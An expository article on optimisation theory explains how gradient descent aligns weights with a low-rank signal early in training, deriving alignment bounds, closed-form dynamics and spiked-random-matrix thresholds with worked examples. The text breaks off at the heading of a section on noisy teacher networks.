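# How gradient descent aligns with a low-rank signal early in training, and how much alignment can be guaranteed

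## The setting: a few signal directions in a high-dimensional space

Gradient descent is the usual way to train a neural network. It starts from initial weights, most often random, and repeatedly changes them by a small step in the direction that lowers the error, or loss, fastest. Theorists who want to know why this works often study problems in which the data have many dimensions but the right answer depends on only a few directions. For example, a medical record might hold ten thousand measurements, while the risk of some disease depends on three weighted sums of them. The rank of the signal is the number of directions that matter, so this signal has a low rank of three.

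To fit a low-rank signal, a model must learn the signal's directions and the right amplitude along each. When training starts from small random weights, the model tends to learn the directions first. The weights turn toward the signal, a process called alignment, while they are still too small to affect the predictions much, so the loss stays nearly flat. Theoretical work studies how alignment happens, how long it takes for a signal of given strength in a given dimension, and how much of it can be guaranteed.

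### One matrix, fitted by a factor that is too wide

The simplest problem that shows the effect is the approximation of a matrix. Let M be a symmetric matrix with d rows and d columns. An eigenvector of M is a direction v that M only stretches, and the eigenvalue λ is the stretch factor, so that Mv = λv. Suppose that M has r positive eigenvalues, with r much smaller than d, and that the rest are zero. Then

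M = λ₁v₁v₁ᵀ + … + λᵣvᵣvᵣᵀ,

where the vᵢ are perpendicular unit vectors. Each vᵢ together with its λᵢ is a spike: one signal direction and its strength. A matrix C that is not symmetric, or not even square, has a similar decomposition into terms σᵢaᵢbᵢᵀ, with one set of perpendicular directions for inputs and another for outputs. The numbers σᵢ ≥ 0 are its singular values.

The model is a matrix U with d rows and k columns, and its prediction for M is UUᵀ, the Gram matrix of the weights. For any unit vector v, the number vᵀUUᵀv is the weight that the model puts on that direction. The loss is

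L(U) = ¼‖UUᵀ − M‖²,

where ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries. Differentiating gives the gradient (UUᵀ − M)U, and so each step of gradient descent is

U ← U + η(M − UUᵀ)U,

with η the step size. *Algorithmic Regularization in Model-free Overparametrized Asymmetric Matrix Factorization* (2022) analyses exactly this loss and this update. The start is U = αG, where G has random entries and the initialisation scale α is small. Proofs often let η shrink to zero, which turns the steps into a continuous motion, dU/dt = (M − UUᵀ)U. This is gradient flow. It can never increase the loss, whereas a finite step can, as Ji and Telgarsky (2018), in *Gradient descent aligns the layers of deep linear networks*, point out.

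The width k is larger than r, so the model is over-parameterised. Xiong, Ding and Du (2023) observe in *How Over-Parameterization Slows Down Gradient Descent in Matrix Sensing* that the true rank is usually unknown, so one picks a k that is surely big enough. The extra columns create a harmless ambiguity. Only the Gram matrix UUᵀ matters, and rotating the columns of U among themselves leaves it unchanged, so no single column has to match any single vᵢ.

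The gradient vanishes at U = 0. Near that point, the term MU has size proportional to α and the term UUᵀU has size proportional to α³, so for small α the early update is almost U ← (I + ηM)U. Repeating this update multiplies U by the same matrix each time, as in the power method, and amplifies its components along the leading eigenvectors of M the most. *Small random initialization is akin to spectral learning* (Stöger and Soltanolkotabi, 2021) bases its proof on this resemblance. Meanwhile the loss stays at ¼‖M‖², up to a correction proportional to α², so U can align almost completely with the leading eigenvectors before the loss changes noticeably.

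### Two networks that lead to the same problem

A two-layer linear network maps an input x to UVᵀx, with separate weight matrices U and V. Suppose the inputs are whitened, meaning that they have unit variance in every direction and no correlations. The squared error then equals ½‖UVᵀ − C‖² plus a constant, where C is the average of the products yxᵀ of outputs and inputs. Martin, Bach and Biroli (2026), in *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks*, stack U on top of V in one tall matrix W. They start from U = 0 and from a V with random orthogonal columns of squared length 2ρ, and recall an older result that W then follows

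dW/dt = AW − ½WWᵀW.

Here A is a symmetric matrix with C and Cᵀ in its off-diagonal blocks and −ρ and ρ along its diagonal. Dividing W by √2 gives the gradient flow of the common model, with A in place of M. Each nonzero singular value σ of C gives A the eigenvalues ±√(σ² + ρ²), which are close to ±σ when the initialization is small. The positive eigenvalues act as the spikes.

Quadratic networks arrive at the same place by another route. Each hidden unit computes (w·x)², which equals the trace of xxᵀwwᵀ, so the average over all units depends on the weights only through a Gram matrix WWᵀ. Martin, Bach and Biroli (2023), in *On the Impact of Overparameterization*, trained such a "student" network on the outputs of a "teacher" network of the same form, averaging over Gaussian inputs. With Δ for the difference between the two Gram matrices, the loss is

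½‖Δ‖² + ¼(Tr Δ)².

The formula also holds for non-Gaussian inputs whose coordinates are independent and match the Gaussian moments up to the fourth. Its extra trace term contributes Tr(Δ)W to the gradient, a multiple of W that changes the length of the weights but not their directions. In *High-Dimensional Analysis of Gradient Flow for Extensive-Width Quadratic Neural Networks*, Martin, Biroli and Bach (2026) subtract ‖w‖² from each squared unit, which removes the trace term on average over Gaussian inputs. They also stress that nobody can recover the individual teacher vectors from the data, only the matrix they form together.

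With finitely many examples, each label of the quadratic network is one linear measurement of M. Recovering a matrix from such measurements is called matrix sensing, and the common model is its limit as the number of random Gaussian measurements goes to infinity.

### Measuring alignment

For a unit vector w and a signal direction v, the overlap is the inner product w·v. Its square lies between 0 and 1 and is the share of w's squared length that points along v. The corresponding share for a whole weight matrix is

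vᵀUUᵀv / Tr(UUᵀ),

and adding this up over v₁, …, vᵣ gives the share of the weights that lies anywhere in the signal.

One can also compare the whole matrices. The 2023 paper on quadratic networks uses Tr(ZM)/(‖Z‖‖M‖) with Z = UUᵀ, which again runs from 0 to 1. This score depends on amplitudes as well as directions. For example, if a signal has strengths 10 and 1, and a model has found both directions exactly but weights them equally, the score is only about 0.77.

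Angles between subspaces avoid the mixing. Let the columns of A and B be orthonormal bases of the learned subspace and the signal subspace, respectively. *Improved Analysis of the Accelerated Noisy Power Method* (2026) gives the standard definition of the principal angles as the arccosines of the singular values of AᵀB. The subspaces coincide only when the largest angle is zero. A bound on the largest angle is therefore strong, because it covers the direction that the model has learned worst. An average can hide a direction that the model has missed completely. For example, if a model has found nine of ten directions perfectly and the tenth not at all, the average squared cosine is 0.9, while the largest angle is 90 degrees. If U is very wide, its columns may span the entire space from the start, and then the subspace worth comparing is the one spanned by its r leading singular directions.

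Before training, a random unit vector in a high-dimensional space has little alignment with the signal. Its squared coordinates sum to 1, so by symmetry each is 1/d on average in d dimensions, and its squared overlap with any fixed direction is also about 1/d. For d = 10,000 that is 0.0001, which corresponds to an overlap of about 0.01 and an angle of 89.4 degrees. Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2020), in *Online Stochastic Gradient Descent on Non-Convex Losses from High-Dimensional Inference*, recall that the chance of a random draw having an overlap above any fixed constant is exponentially small in the dimension. They use the term weak recovery for reaching an overlap that does not shrink to zero as the dimension grows.

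Extra width helps in a limited way. The k columns of a random U span a k-dimensional subspace, and the squared cosine of the angle between v and that subspace is about k/d. With k = 100 and d = 10,000, the angle falls to roughly 84 degrees. Stöger and Soltanolkotabi find that this is why wider models need fewer steps to align. But the share of the total weight that lies along v is still 1/d at any width, and training has to raise it by a factor of thousands.

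### Alignment between layers is something else

In the theory of deep linear networks, "alignment" also describes how neighbouring layers fit each other. For networks trained to separate two classes of data, Ji and Telgarsky prove that |v·u| tends to 1, where u is the leading output direction of one layer and v is the leading input direction of the next. Their bound on (v·u)² is 1 minus a constant divided by the squared size of the later layer, and the constant depends only on the starting weights. The bound becomes informative once the weights have grown large, late in training.

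In *On Alignment in Deep Linear Neural Networks*, Radhakrishnan, Nichani and colleagues (2020) extended the definition to networks with several outputs by requiring every layer's output directions to coincide with the next layer's input directions. They showed that, for networks of three or more layers under squared loss, this property can persist throughout training only if a single pair of bases diagonalises both the input correlations and the input–output correlations. Matrix factorisation satisfies this condition, but multi-class classification generally does not.

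Neither property implies anything about the signal at the start of training. For example, the common model UUᵀ can be read as a two-layer network with first layer Uᵀ and second layer U. These layers match each other perfectly throughout training, even at the start, when U is random and nearly perpendicular to every vᵢ. Below, "alignment" on its own means alignment with the signal.

### Kernels, and features that stay fixed or move

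Researchers use a kernel to describe what a nonlinear network has learned, because no single matrix UUᵀ does so. A kernel is a function K(x, x′) that measures the similarity of two inputs as the inner product of their features, φ(x)·φ(x′). The features can be any list of numbers computed from the input, such as the activations of a hidden layer. On P data points, the kernel's values form a P × P matrix.

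Ridge regression, the basic way to predict from fixed features, chooses output weights that minimise the squared error plus λ times the weights' squared length. If K is the kernel matrix and y is the vector of targets, the fitted values on the training data are K(K + λI)⁻¹y. Ridge regression thus multiplies the part of y along an eigenvector of K with eigenvalue κ by κ/(κ + λ). It keeps nearly all of a target that lies along the leading eigenvectors, and removes most of a target that lies along eigenvectors with small eigenvalues.

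This is the motive for kernel-target alignment, which Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021), in *Neural Networks as Kernel Learners*, compute as

yᵀKy / (‖K‖ ‖y‖²).

Kernel-target alignment is 1 when K is proportional to yyᵀ and 1/√P when K is proportional to the identity, which treats all P points as equally dissimilar. Jiang, Cohen and Li (2025), in *Understanding the Evolution of the Neural Tangent Kernel*, split the target into shares (y·uᵢ)²/‖y‖² along the kernel's eigenvectors uᵢ. These shares sum to 1, and kernel-target alignment is their sum after each is weighted by the relative size of its eigenvalue. Alignment can therefore rise because the eigenvectors turn toward the target or because a few eigenvalues come to dominate, and we can't distinguish these causes from the alignment value alone.

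Measured alignment also depends on whether the features are centred and which norm is used for K. Cortes, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2012), in *Algorithms for Learning Kernels Based on Centered Alignment*, argue for subtracting the mean from the features first. On five data sets, the correlation between the alignment of various kernels and their accuracy was between 0.94 and 0.998 with centring. Without centring, it was −0.45 on one data set. Centring changes nothing for linear features of zero-mean data. *The Optimization Landscape of SGD Across the Feature Learning Strength* (2024) reports that alignment sometimes dips before the loss drops when it is measured with the Frobenius norm, but rises when it is measured with the nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values). This makes it harder to establish whether the rise in alignment or the drop in loss comes first.

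The kernel most common in this theory is the neural tangent kernel. Its features are the derivatives of the network's output f(x) with respect to all the weights θ:

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x)·∇f(x′).

By the chain rule, a gradient step that reduces the error on a training point x′ also shifts the output at x by an amount proportional to the neural tangent kernel K(x, x′). For a two-layer linear network f(x) = aᵀWx, Atanasov and colleagues give this kernel as xᵀWᵀWx′ + ‖a‖²xᵀx′. The second term treats all input directions alike, but the first contains the Gram matrix WᵀW, so the kernel aligns with the signal as WᵀW does.

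Whether it turns at all depends on the training regime. In a random-features model, the hidden weights stay at their random initial values and training changes only the output weights. In very wide networks with the standard scaling, training changes all the weights, but each moves so little that the tangent kernel stays at its initial value, so training amounts to regression with a frozen kernel. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) classes both as fixed-feature theories, though the tangent kernel is the richer of the two. Frozen-kernel training is usually called "lazy", and training in which the features move is called "rich".

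Scale largely determines whether training is rich or lazy. According to the survey *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), shrinking a network's output pushes it toward the rich regime, and enlarging the output pushes it toward the lazy one. The small α in the common model likewise favors the rich regime. Stöger and Soltanolkotabi note that tangent-kernel theory requires a larger initialization, and that in low-rank matrix recovery, training from that initialization fails to find the true matrix even approximately. With fixed features, the share of the weights in the signal directions stays near its random initial value, so there is no early alignment.

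### What "lower bound" means

A lower bound on alignment guarantees that the overlap is at least some stated value by time t. An upper bound on time gives the same type of guarantee, for example that T steps are enough to bring the angle below θ. A lower bound on time or samples is an impossibility result, showing that the algorithm cannot reach the stated overlap with fewer steps or less data.

Ben Arous and colleagues prove both for online stochastic gradient descent, which uses each data point once. In one of their cases, the data depend on a single hidden direction in N dimensions only through a square. With a suitable step size and many more than N(log N)² samples, the overlap with that direction tends to 1. With far fewer than N log N samples, it stays near zero throughout the run. The two thresholds differ by a factor of log N, about 9 when N is 10,000, and neither theorem covers sample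 sizes between them.

*Non-asymptotic implicit bias of logistic regression at early-stage gradient descent dynamics* (2026) states a "lower bound on the tangential alignment", but this quantity shrinks as the weights turn toward the target direction. The theorem therefore gives a minimum time for reaching weak alignment, but does not guarantee that the weights ever reach it.

Xiong and colleagues prove a lower bound on the remaining error. For the common model with k > r, a small random start and a small constant step size, they show that after an initial period ‖UUᵀ − M‖² is at least (α²/t)², leaving out factors such as the dimension and the step size. With k = r, the error falls exponentially. Convergence is slower with k > r because the extra directions in U shrink gradually, although the part of U in the signal directions converges fast. The bound therefore limits how soon the fit becomes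 exact, but U can already align very well with the signal long before then.

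## Exact growth along signal directions in linear models (from 1982)

The mathematics of early alignment is older than deep learning. Oja (1982), in *A Simplified Neuron Model as a Principal Component Analyzer*, studied a single model neuron that receives an input vector x and sends out the weighted sum y = w·x. Under the Hebbian rule from neuroscience, each weight grows in proportion to the product of its input and the output. The weights would then grow forever, so modellers usually rescaled w to length 1 after every step. Oja expanded the rescaled rule for a small step γ and obtained

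w ← w + γy(x − yw).

The extra term −γy²w keeps the length of w close to 1 without any division. Averaging over the inputs and letting the steps shrink gives

dw/dt = Cw − (wᵀCw)w,

where C is the average of xxᵀ. If only one direction c has the largest eigenvalue of C, then w converges to c or −c, whichever is closer at the start. For zero-mean data, c is the direction in which the data vary most, and the projection of the data onto it is their first principal component.

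The proof rests on a cancellation. Let w₁, w₂, … be the components of w along the eigenvectors of C, with eigenvalues λ₁ > λ₂ ≥ …, and look at the ratios θᵢ = wᵢ/w₁. The term (wᵀCw)w shrinks all components by the same factor, so it drops out of the ratios:

dθᵢ/dt = (λᵢ − λ₁)θᵢ.

Each unwanted component therefore decays exponentially relative to the wanted one, at a rate equal to the gap between their eigenvalues. In Oja's example, each input is a fixed unit vector plus noise of variance σ² in every coordinate. The signal direction then has eigenvalue 1 + σ², and all others have σ². The gap is 1 for any σ², so on average the noise level does not affect how fast the neuron's weights align with the signal. This ignores the random fluctuations of individual inputs, which Oja's averaging removes.

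With a single column u, the gradient flow of the common model is du/dt = Mu − ‖u‖²u. This differs from Oja's equation only in the number that multiplies the last term, and that number cancels from the ratios. When M = C, the direction of the weights therefore follows exactly the same path under both equations, but the length tends to 1 under Oja's equation and to √λ₁ in the model. For this reason, Martin and colleagues call the matrix equation dU/dt = (M − UUᵀ)U Oja flow at any width. *Global Convergence of Oja's Component Flow for General Square Matrices* (2025) proves exponential convergence for a version of the flow whose matrix need not be symmetric.

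### A closed form for the Gram matrix

Fukumizu (1998), in *Effect of Batch Learning in Multilayer Neural Networks*, connected Oja's flow to the training of networks. He considered a two-layer linear network x ↦ BAx whose layers start out balanced, meaning that AAᵀ = BᵀB. Stacked as described above, the two layers follow an equation of Oja's type, and the Gram matrix of the stack obeys a matrix Riccati equation, a kind of quadratic differential equation with an explicit solution. For the common model, with Z = UUᵀ, the Riccati equation is

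dZ/dt = MZ + ZM − 2Z²,

and the solution, in the form that Martin and colleagues give for any symmetric M and any width, is

Z(t) = e^(tM) U₀ [I + 2U₀ᵀ(∫₀ᵗ e^(2sM) ds)U₀]⁻¹ U₀ᵀ e^(tM).

Here e^(tM) has the same eigenvectors as M, with eigenvalue e^(λt) in place of λ. The two outer factors amplify the starting weights, and the inverse in the middle slows the growth. While the weights are small, the bracket is close to the identity, which leaves Z(t) ≈ e^(tM)U₀U₀ᵀe^(tM). This is the linear phase. The weight on a spike v of strength λ grows as

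vᵀZ(t)v ≈ e^(2λt) vᵀZ(0)v,

while the weight on a direction with eigenvalue zero stays where it was. The exponent is 2λ because the weights themselves grow as e^(λt) and the Gram matrix is quadratic in them.

The bracket is an invertible k × k matrix at every time, so it can mix the columns but cannot change the subspace they span. That subspace is always the initial column space transformed by e^(tM), even after the weights have stopped growing. The column space therefore evolves under gradient flow exactly as it would in a continuous power method.

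Fukumizu used the solution to explain overtraining, in which the error on new data falls and then rises again. With H hidden units, the slowest terms in his solution decay at a rate set by the gap between the H-th and (H+1)-th singular values of the noisy input–output matrix. If H exceeds the true rank, both values come from noise and the gap is of order 1/√N for N examples, so the surplus units settle slowly. For large N, he found a period in the middle of training when these units have fitted less of the noise, and the error on new data is lower, than at the end.

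### The logistic curve

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, asked how long a linear network takes to learn each part of its task. They assumed whitened inputs and split the input–output correlations into modes, each with one input direction, one output direction and a singular value s. Each mode has a vector of weights into the hidden layer and another out of it. During training, the two vectors of a mode make each other longer and more aligned, while vectors of different modes drive each other towards being perpendicular.

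This competition makes the general equations hard to solve mode by mode. Saxe and colleagues therefore chose a start in which the modes are already perpendicular and the two vectors of each mode are already parallel. Only their lengths a and b still change:

τ da/dt = b(s − ab),  τ db/dt = a(s − ab),

where τ is the inverse of the learning rate. The difference a² − b² stays constant. If a = b, the product ab obeys the same equation as the weight z on a spike of strength λ = s in the common model, dz/dt = 2z(λ − z), apart from the unit of time. Its solution is

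z(t) = λz₀e^(2λt) / (λ + z₀(e^(2λt) − 1)).

This is a logistic curve, which rises exponentially at first and then levels off at λ. It reaches λ/2 when e^(2λt) = (λ − z₀)/z₀, which is at about t = (1/(2λ)) ln(λ/z₀) when z₀ is small. Doubling the signal strength λ roughly halves this time, while reducing z₀ lengthens it only logarithmically.

To check the formula, Saxe and colleagues trained a linear network from small random weights on 32 perpendicular input patterns, each paired with a list of 1,000 features. The measured modes closely followed the predicted growth curves, even though the initial weights did not satisfy the special conditions. A network with tanh units behaved similarly on this task, but they thought this similarity probably depended on the problem.

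In the special start, each mode already points in the right direction, so the logistic curve describes only how its amplitude grows. Describing how the modes turn requires the general closed form. *Understanding Incremental Learning with Closed-form Solution to Gradient Flow* (Min and Vidal, 2025) analyses this form for the common model from any start in which UUᵀ is invertible, which requires a width of at least d. Min and Vidal find that if the starting weights have size α, the spike λ emerges at a time of about (1/λ) ln(1/α). If the spikes have distinct strengths and α is small enough, UUᵀ lies within a chosen error of the best rank-1 approximation during one time interval, the best rank-2 approximation during a later one, and so on.

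Their formulas also show how small the initialization must be. Suppose the spikes have strengths 1 and 0.5, the tolerance is 0.01, and the initialization puts the same weight α² on every eigenvector of M. The rank-1 approximation then holds over some time interval only if α² is below 10⁻⁶. At α² = 10⁻⁸, the interval runs from time 11.5 to 13.8.

### A lower bound from a few lines of algebra

The closed form holds for gradient flow, but practical training takes finite steps. With one column and one spike, a direct argument covers them. Let M = λvvᵀ and split the weights as u = pv + q, with q perpendicular to v. One step of gradient descent gives

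p ← (1 + ηλ − η‖u‖²)p,  q ← (1 − η‖u‖²)q.

As long as η‖u‖² is below 1, the ratio |p|/‖q‖ grows in each step by the factor

(1 + ηλ − η‖u‖²)/(1 − η‖u‖²) = 1 + ηλ/(1 − η‖u‖²) ≥ 1 + ηλ.

The squared overlap is a = p²/(p² + ‖q‖²), so a/(1 − a) is the square of this ratio. After t steps it has grown at least by g = (1 + ηλ)^(2t), and solving for a gives

aₜ ≥ a₀g/(a₀g + 1 − a₀).

This lower bound on alignment requires only that η‖u‖² stay below 1, which is easy to ensure by choosing ηλ ≤ ½ and starting with ‖u‖² ≤ λ. If s = ‖u‖², the squared length after a step is at most s(1 + ηλ − ηs)². For ηλ ≤ ½, this expression increases with s up to s = λ, where it equals λ. So ‖u‖² never exceeds λ, η‖u‖² never exceeds ½, and the bound holds for the whole run.

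The bound is also nearly exact while the weights are small, because the growth factor is then barely above 1 + ηλ. In gradient flow, the bound becomes an equality with g = e^(2λt), so the weights cannot align sooner than it guarantees. From a typical random start in d dimensions, they reach a squared overlap of one half after a time of about ln(d)/(2λ).

### A worked example

Let d = 10,000, λ = 1 and η = 0.01, and suppose the initial squared overlap equals its average, a₀ = 1/d = 0.0001. The squared overlap reaches one half when a₀g = 1 − a₀, or g = 9,999. Each step multiplies g by 1.01² = 1.0201, so this happens by about step 463. The guaranteed squared overlap is small for most of that time. It is only 0.0007 after 100 steps and 0.04 after 300, but it passes 0.9 by step 574.

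Halving the signal strength to 0.5 moves the halfway point to about step 924, while raising the dimension a hundredfold, to 1,000,000, moves it only to about step 694. This is because the time to the halfway point is inversely proportional to the signal strength but depends on the dimension only through its logarithm.

A random start can be worse than average. In high dimensions, d·a₀ behaves like the square of a standard normal variable, which falls below 0.01 about 8% of the time. When d·a₀ = 0.01, the delay is 231 steps. A guarantee that holds with high probability has to allow for such starts, but the delay again grows only logarithmically as a₀ shrinks.

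The fit comes later than the alignment. Suppose p², the weight along v, starts at 10⁻⁸ and the total weight ‖u‖² starts at 10⁻⁴. At step 463, half of the weight lies along v, but p² is still only about 10⁻⁴ and the loss has fallen by about 0.02%. The fit is half complete, with p² = 0.5, only near step 926, when the squared overlap is at least 0.9999. Starting with a smaller u in the same direction would delay the fit further but leave the alignment at step 463, because the bound depends on the starting direction and not on the starting length.

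### Wider models

With k columns, the single number ‖u‖² gives way to the k × k matrix UᵀU. Let p = Uᵀv hold the signal components of all columns, and let Q be the part of U perpendicular to v. A step then gives

p ← [(1 + ηλ)I − ηUᵀU]p,  Q ← Q(I − ηUᵀU).

The last term no longer cancels from the ratio. It slows growth most in the combinations of columns that are already large, which carry the signal once it has grown. It hardly affects the rest of Q.

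A weaker guarantee still holds if ηβ ≤ 1, where β is the largest eigenvalue of UᵀU. In each step, ‖p‖ grows by a factor of at least 1 + ηλ − ηβ, and ‖Q‖ cannot grow. For instance, while β is below a tenth of λ, the ratio ‖p‖/‖Q‖ grows by a factor of at least 1 + 0.9ηλ per step. The width-one formula is thus a good guide only while the weights are small.

A case with an exact solution shows the failure. Let U be as wide as the dimension, d = 10,000, and start from UUᵀ = α²I, with λ = 1. The weight along v follows the logistic curve, while Min and Vidal's formula gives each of the other 9,999 directions the weight α²/(1 + 2α²t). If α² = 10⁻⁸, the other directions start with a total weight of 10⁻⁴, and the share of the weights along v rises to about 0.9999. If α² = 10⁻⁵, they start with a total of 0.1. The share along v reaches 0.91 by time 10, whereas the width-one formula would predict 0.99998,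 and then barely rises. The other directions decay so slowly that the share reaches 0.99 only at about time 445,000. A wide model needs a small initialization to align well in this sense, whereas a single column aligns from any initialization that satisfies the condition of the bound.

### Several spikes and the eigenvalue gap

Now let M have r signal eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ … ≥ λᵣ, and let λᵣ₊₁ be the next one, which may come from noise. Take k = r columns. In the linear phase, the weights after t steps are (I + ηM)ᵗU₀. The part of U in the signal subspace grows in every direction at least by (1 + ηλᵣ)ᵗ, and the part outside grows at most by (1 + ηλᵣ₊₁)ᵗ, provided that η is small enough for any negative eigenvalues not to matter. If θ is the largest principal angle between the column space and the signal subspace, it follows that

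tan θₜ ≤ [(1 + ηλᵣ₊₁)/(1 + ηλᵣ)]ᵗ tan θ₀.

This is the standard bound for subspace iteration, the power method applied to several vectors at once. For small steps, the right-hand side is close to e^(−(λᵣ − λᵣ₊₁)ηt) tan θ₀. In gradient flow, the corresponding bound holds at all times, because e^(tM) maps the starting column space exactly to the column space at time t.

The rate of alignment is the gap between the weakest signal strength and the largest non-signal strength, so making the stronger signals larger doesn't increase it. If the signal strengths are 3, 2 and 1 and all others are zero, the gap is 1. If one of the others rises to 0.9, the gap falls to 0.1 and the same reduction in angle takes about ten times as long. Gaps between the signal strengths don't affect this bound. When two signals are equally strong, gradient descent still aligns with the plane they span, though it never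 separates them into individual directions.

The starting angle θ₀ depends on the number of columns as well as the dimension d. For r random columns, tan θ₀ is typically of order √(dr), because some combination of them is nearly orthogonal to the signal subspace. Doubling the number of columns mostly avoids this problem and reduces the corresponding quantity to order √(d/r). This shortens the time by only about ln(r) divided by the gap.

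Martin and colleagues computed how fast UUᵀ approaches its limit late in training, for an invertible M with distinct eigenvalues. With m columns, and at least m positive eigenvalues, the flow from a random start selects the m largest eigenvalues with probability one. The error then decays at the rate

min(2λₘ, λₘ − λₘ₊₁).

The first term comes from the weakest amplitude settling, and the second from the subspace rotating. The second term is smaller unless λₘ₊₁ is negative and larger in magnitude than λₘ. The eigenvalue gap therefore limits the end of training as well as the beginning. In a large random matrix, neighbouring eigenvalues are only about 1/d apart, and the limit of many directions at once needs separate treatment.

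### Small steps and large steps

In the worked example, gradient flow reaches a squared overlap of one half at time 4.605. Gradient descent with η = 0.01 takes 463 steps, which is a time ηt of 4.63. With η = 0.001 it takes 4,608 steps, or a time of 4.61, so ten times the computation brings the timing less than half a percent closer to that of the flow. With η = 0.1 it takes about 49 steps, and the time differs from that of the flow by only 6%.

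Small steps also nearly preserve the structure that the exact solutions rely on. In the two-factor model of Saxe and colleagues, gradient flow conserves the imbalance a² − b², while each finite step multiplies it by 1 − η²(s − ab)². At η = 0.01 and s = 1, each step on the initial plateau removes about 0.01% of the imbalance, or about 9% over 900 steps. At η = 0.001, the plateau takes ten times as many steps, but each step removes a hundredth as much, for a total of about 0.9%. Moon (2026) notes in *State-Dependent Lyapunov Analysis of Rank-1 Matrix Factorization* that discrete gradient descent has no exact counterpart of this invariant, so convergence proofs must track the imbalance even for small steps.

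As the step size increases, the fit fails first. Near the solution of the width-one model, the curvature of the loss along v is 2λ, so a step multiplies a small error in length by 1 − 2ηλ. The error grows once ηλ exceeds 1. This agrees with the general rule, cited in *Muon learns balanced solutions in matrix factorization without slow saddle-to-saddle dynamics* (Rhee, Simon and Karkada, 2026), that the largest stable step size for gradient descent is 2 divided by the top eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss.

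They describe training above the threshold as divergent, but Moon's analysis of a target with a single singular value σ is finer. When the two factors are equal and lie along the signal, their squared weight, measured in units of σ, follows

s ← s(1 + h − hs)², with h = ησ.

For h below 1, gradient descent converges to an exact fit from almost every start in an explicit region, which includes small starts. Liang and Montúfar had shown that, for these values of h and a target that is a single number, almost every start outside the region diverges. For h between 1 and √5 − 1 (about 1.24), gradient descent ends up oscillating between two values. At h = 1.1, for example, the squared weight alternates between 0.66 and 1.25 and never reaches 1.

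In Moon's theorem, the parts of the weights outside the signal still vanish despite the oscillation. The width-one common model illustrates why, since alignment there deteriorates in a step only if η‖u‖² exceeds 1 + ηλ/2. At ηλ = 1.1, η‖u‖² is about 1.37 on every second step. This violates the condition of the elementary bound, but the ratio of signal to orthogonal component still grows about tenfold over each pair of steps.

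With several spikes, the strongest limits the step size and the weakest determines the waiting time. If the strengths are 100 and 1, η must stay below about 0.01. In 10,000 dimensions, the weak signal then needs roughly 463 steps, as in the worked example, even at the largest stable step size. Rhee and colleagues describe this with the condition number, the ratio of the largest to the smallest signal strength, which limits how fast gradient descent can converge.

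Depth makes the choice of step size harder. For a linear network with L weight matrices that start at equal strength, Saxe and colleagues found that the strength u of a mode follows

τ du/dt = L u^(2 − 2/L)(s − u).

Early growth is exponential with L = 2 and slower with L = 3, where the learning time depends on a power of the starting strength instead of its logarithm. Starting from u = 10⁻⁸ with s = 1 and τ = 1, three matrices take roughly 460 units of time to learn the mode, while two take about 9. In very deep networks, the best step size shrinks in proportion to 1/L. Saxe and colleagues confirmed this scaling on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with networks of 3 to 100 layers.

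The step sizes proven to work for deep linear networks can be far smaller than practice requires. Radhakrishnan and colleagues give an explicit step size for networks whose layers are aligned with each other and with the data, and prove that the error then falls exponentially. For three layers, whitened inputs and a signal of strength 1, their bound on the step size is about 0.23 times the square of the smallest starting singular value. If that value is 10⁻⁴, the largest step the theorem allows is about 2 × 10⁻⁹, although a balanced solution becomes unstable only at steps above ⅔. The bound is this small because it guarantees steady progress from the first step, when the weights are tiny.

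Rhee and colleagues compare gradient descent with Muon, a recent optimiser that sets all nonzero singular values of the gradient to 1 before each step. Once the weights have aligned, Muon grows every signal by the same amount per step, regardless of its strength, so weak signals reach their full size first. Muon does not diverge at large step sizes, but it oscillates around the solution until the step size decreases. For factors wide enough to fit the target exactly, Rhee and colleagues designed a schedule that reaches almost perfect alignment in two steps. They support these results with calculations and experiments instead of full proofs. The logarithmic wait at small weights therefore comes from gradient descent, whose steps are proportional to the weights, and not from matrix factorisation itself.

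## Noisy data from a low-rank teacher (from 2018)

In the worked examples above, the matrix M contained only signal. With noisy measurements, M is the signal plus noise. Gradient descent still aligns with the leading directions of M, but the noise tilts those directions away from the true ones. A guarantee about alignment with the true directions therefore has to account for both the angle between the weights and the leading directions of M, which shrinks exponentially during training, and the tilt, which training does not change. If the tilt is 19 degrees, fully trained weights end up 19 degrees from the signal, regardless of how small the steps are or how long training runs.

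### When a spike leaves the noise

The size of the tilt depends on how strong the signal is relative to the noise. Baik, Ben Arous and Péché (2005), in *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices*, worked this out for a covariance matrix estimated from n samples of d Gaussian variables, where n/d approaches a fixed γ² ≥ 1 as both grow. Even if every direction has a true variance of 1, the eigenvalues of the estimate spread over an interval from (1 − 1/γ)² to (1 + 1/γ)², called the noise bulk. With four samples per variable, γ is 2 and the bulk runs from 0.25 to 2.25.

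Now let one direction have a larger true variance ℓ. The largest eigenvalue separates from the bulk only if ℓ exceeds 1 + 1/γ, and then it settles at

ℓ(1 + 1/(γ²(ℓ − 1))).

For γ = 2 the threshold is 1.5. A direction with variance 1.4 leaves the largest eigenvalue at the bulk edge, 2.25, while a direction with variance 2 moves it to 2.5. Researchers call this change the BBP transition, after the initials of its discoverers. Baik and colleagues derived the threshold by calculation and said they had no intuitive explanation for it. Their proof covers complex-valued data, and they conjectured the same threshold for real data. *Limits of Spiked Random Matrices II* (2011) resolved the conjecture, including what happens when the variance is very close to the threshold.

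A network's input–output matrix is usually rectangular, so the relevant quantities are singular values. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2011), in *The Singular Values and Vectors of Low Rank Perturbations*, added a few spikes of strength s̄ to an n × m noise matrix X. They assumed that the spike directions are random and independent of the noise. An observed singular value z outside the bulk must then approximately solve

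(1/n) Tr[z(z²I − XXᵀ)⁻¹] · (1/m) Tr[z(z²I − XᵀX)⁻¹] = 1/s̄².

The left-hand side decreases as z moves away from the bulk, so it is largest at the edge. If the signal is so weak that 1/s̄² exceeds this maximum, the equation has no solution and no singular value leaves the bulk. For a single spike below the threshold, Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi also prove, under a condition on the noise that Gaussian matrices satisfy, that the overlap between the leading observed direction and the true one tends to zero. The threshold depends on how the density of the noise singular values falls near the edge. If the density does not fall to zero there, the threshold is zero, and even a very weak spike produces a singular value outside the bulk.

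### A student network and a noisy teacher

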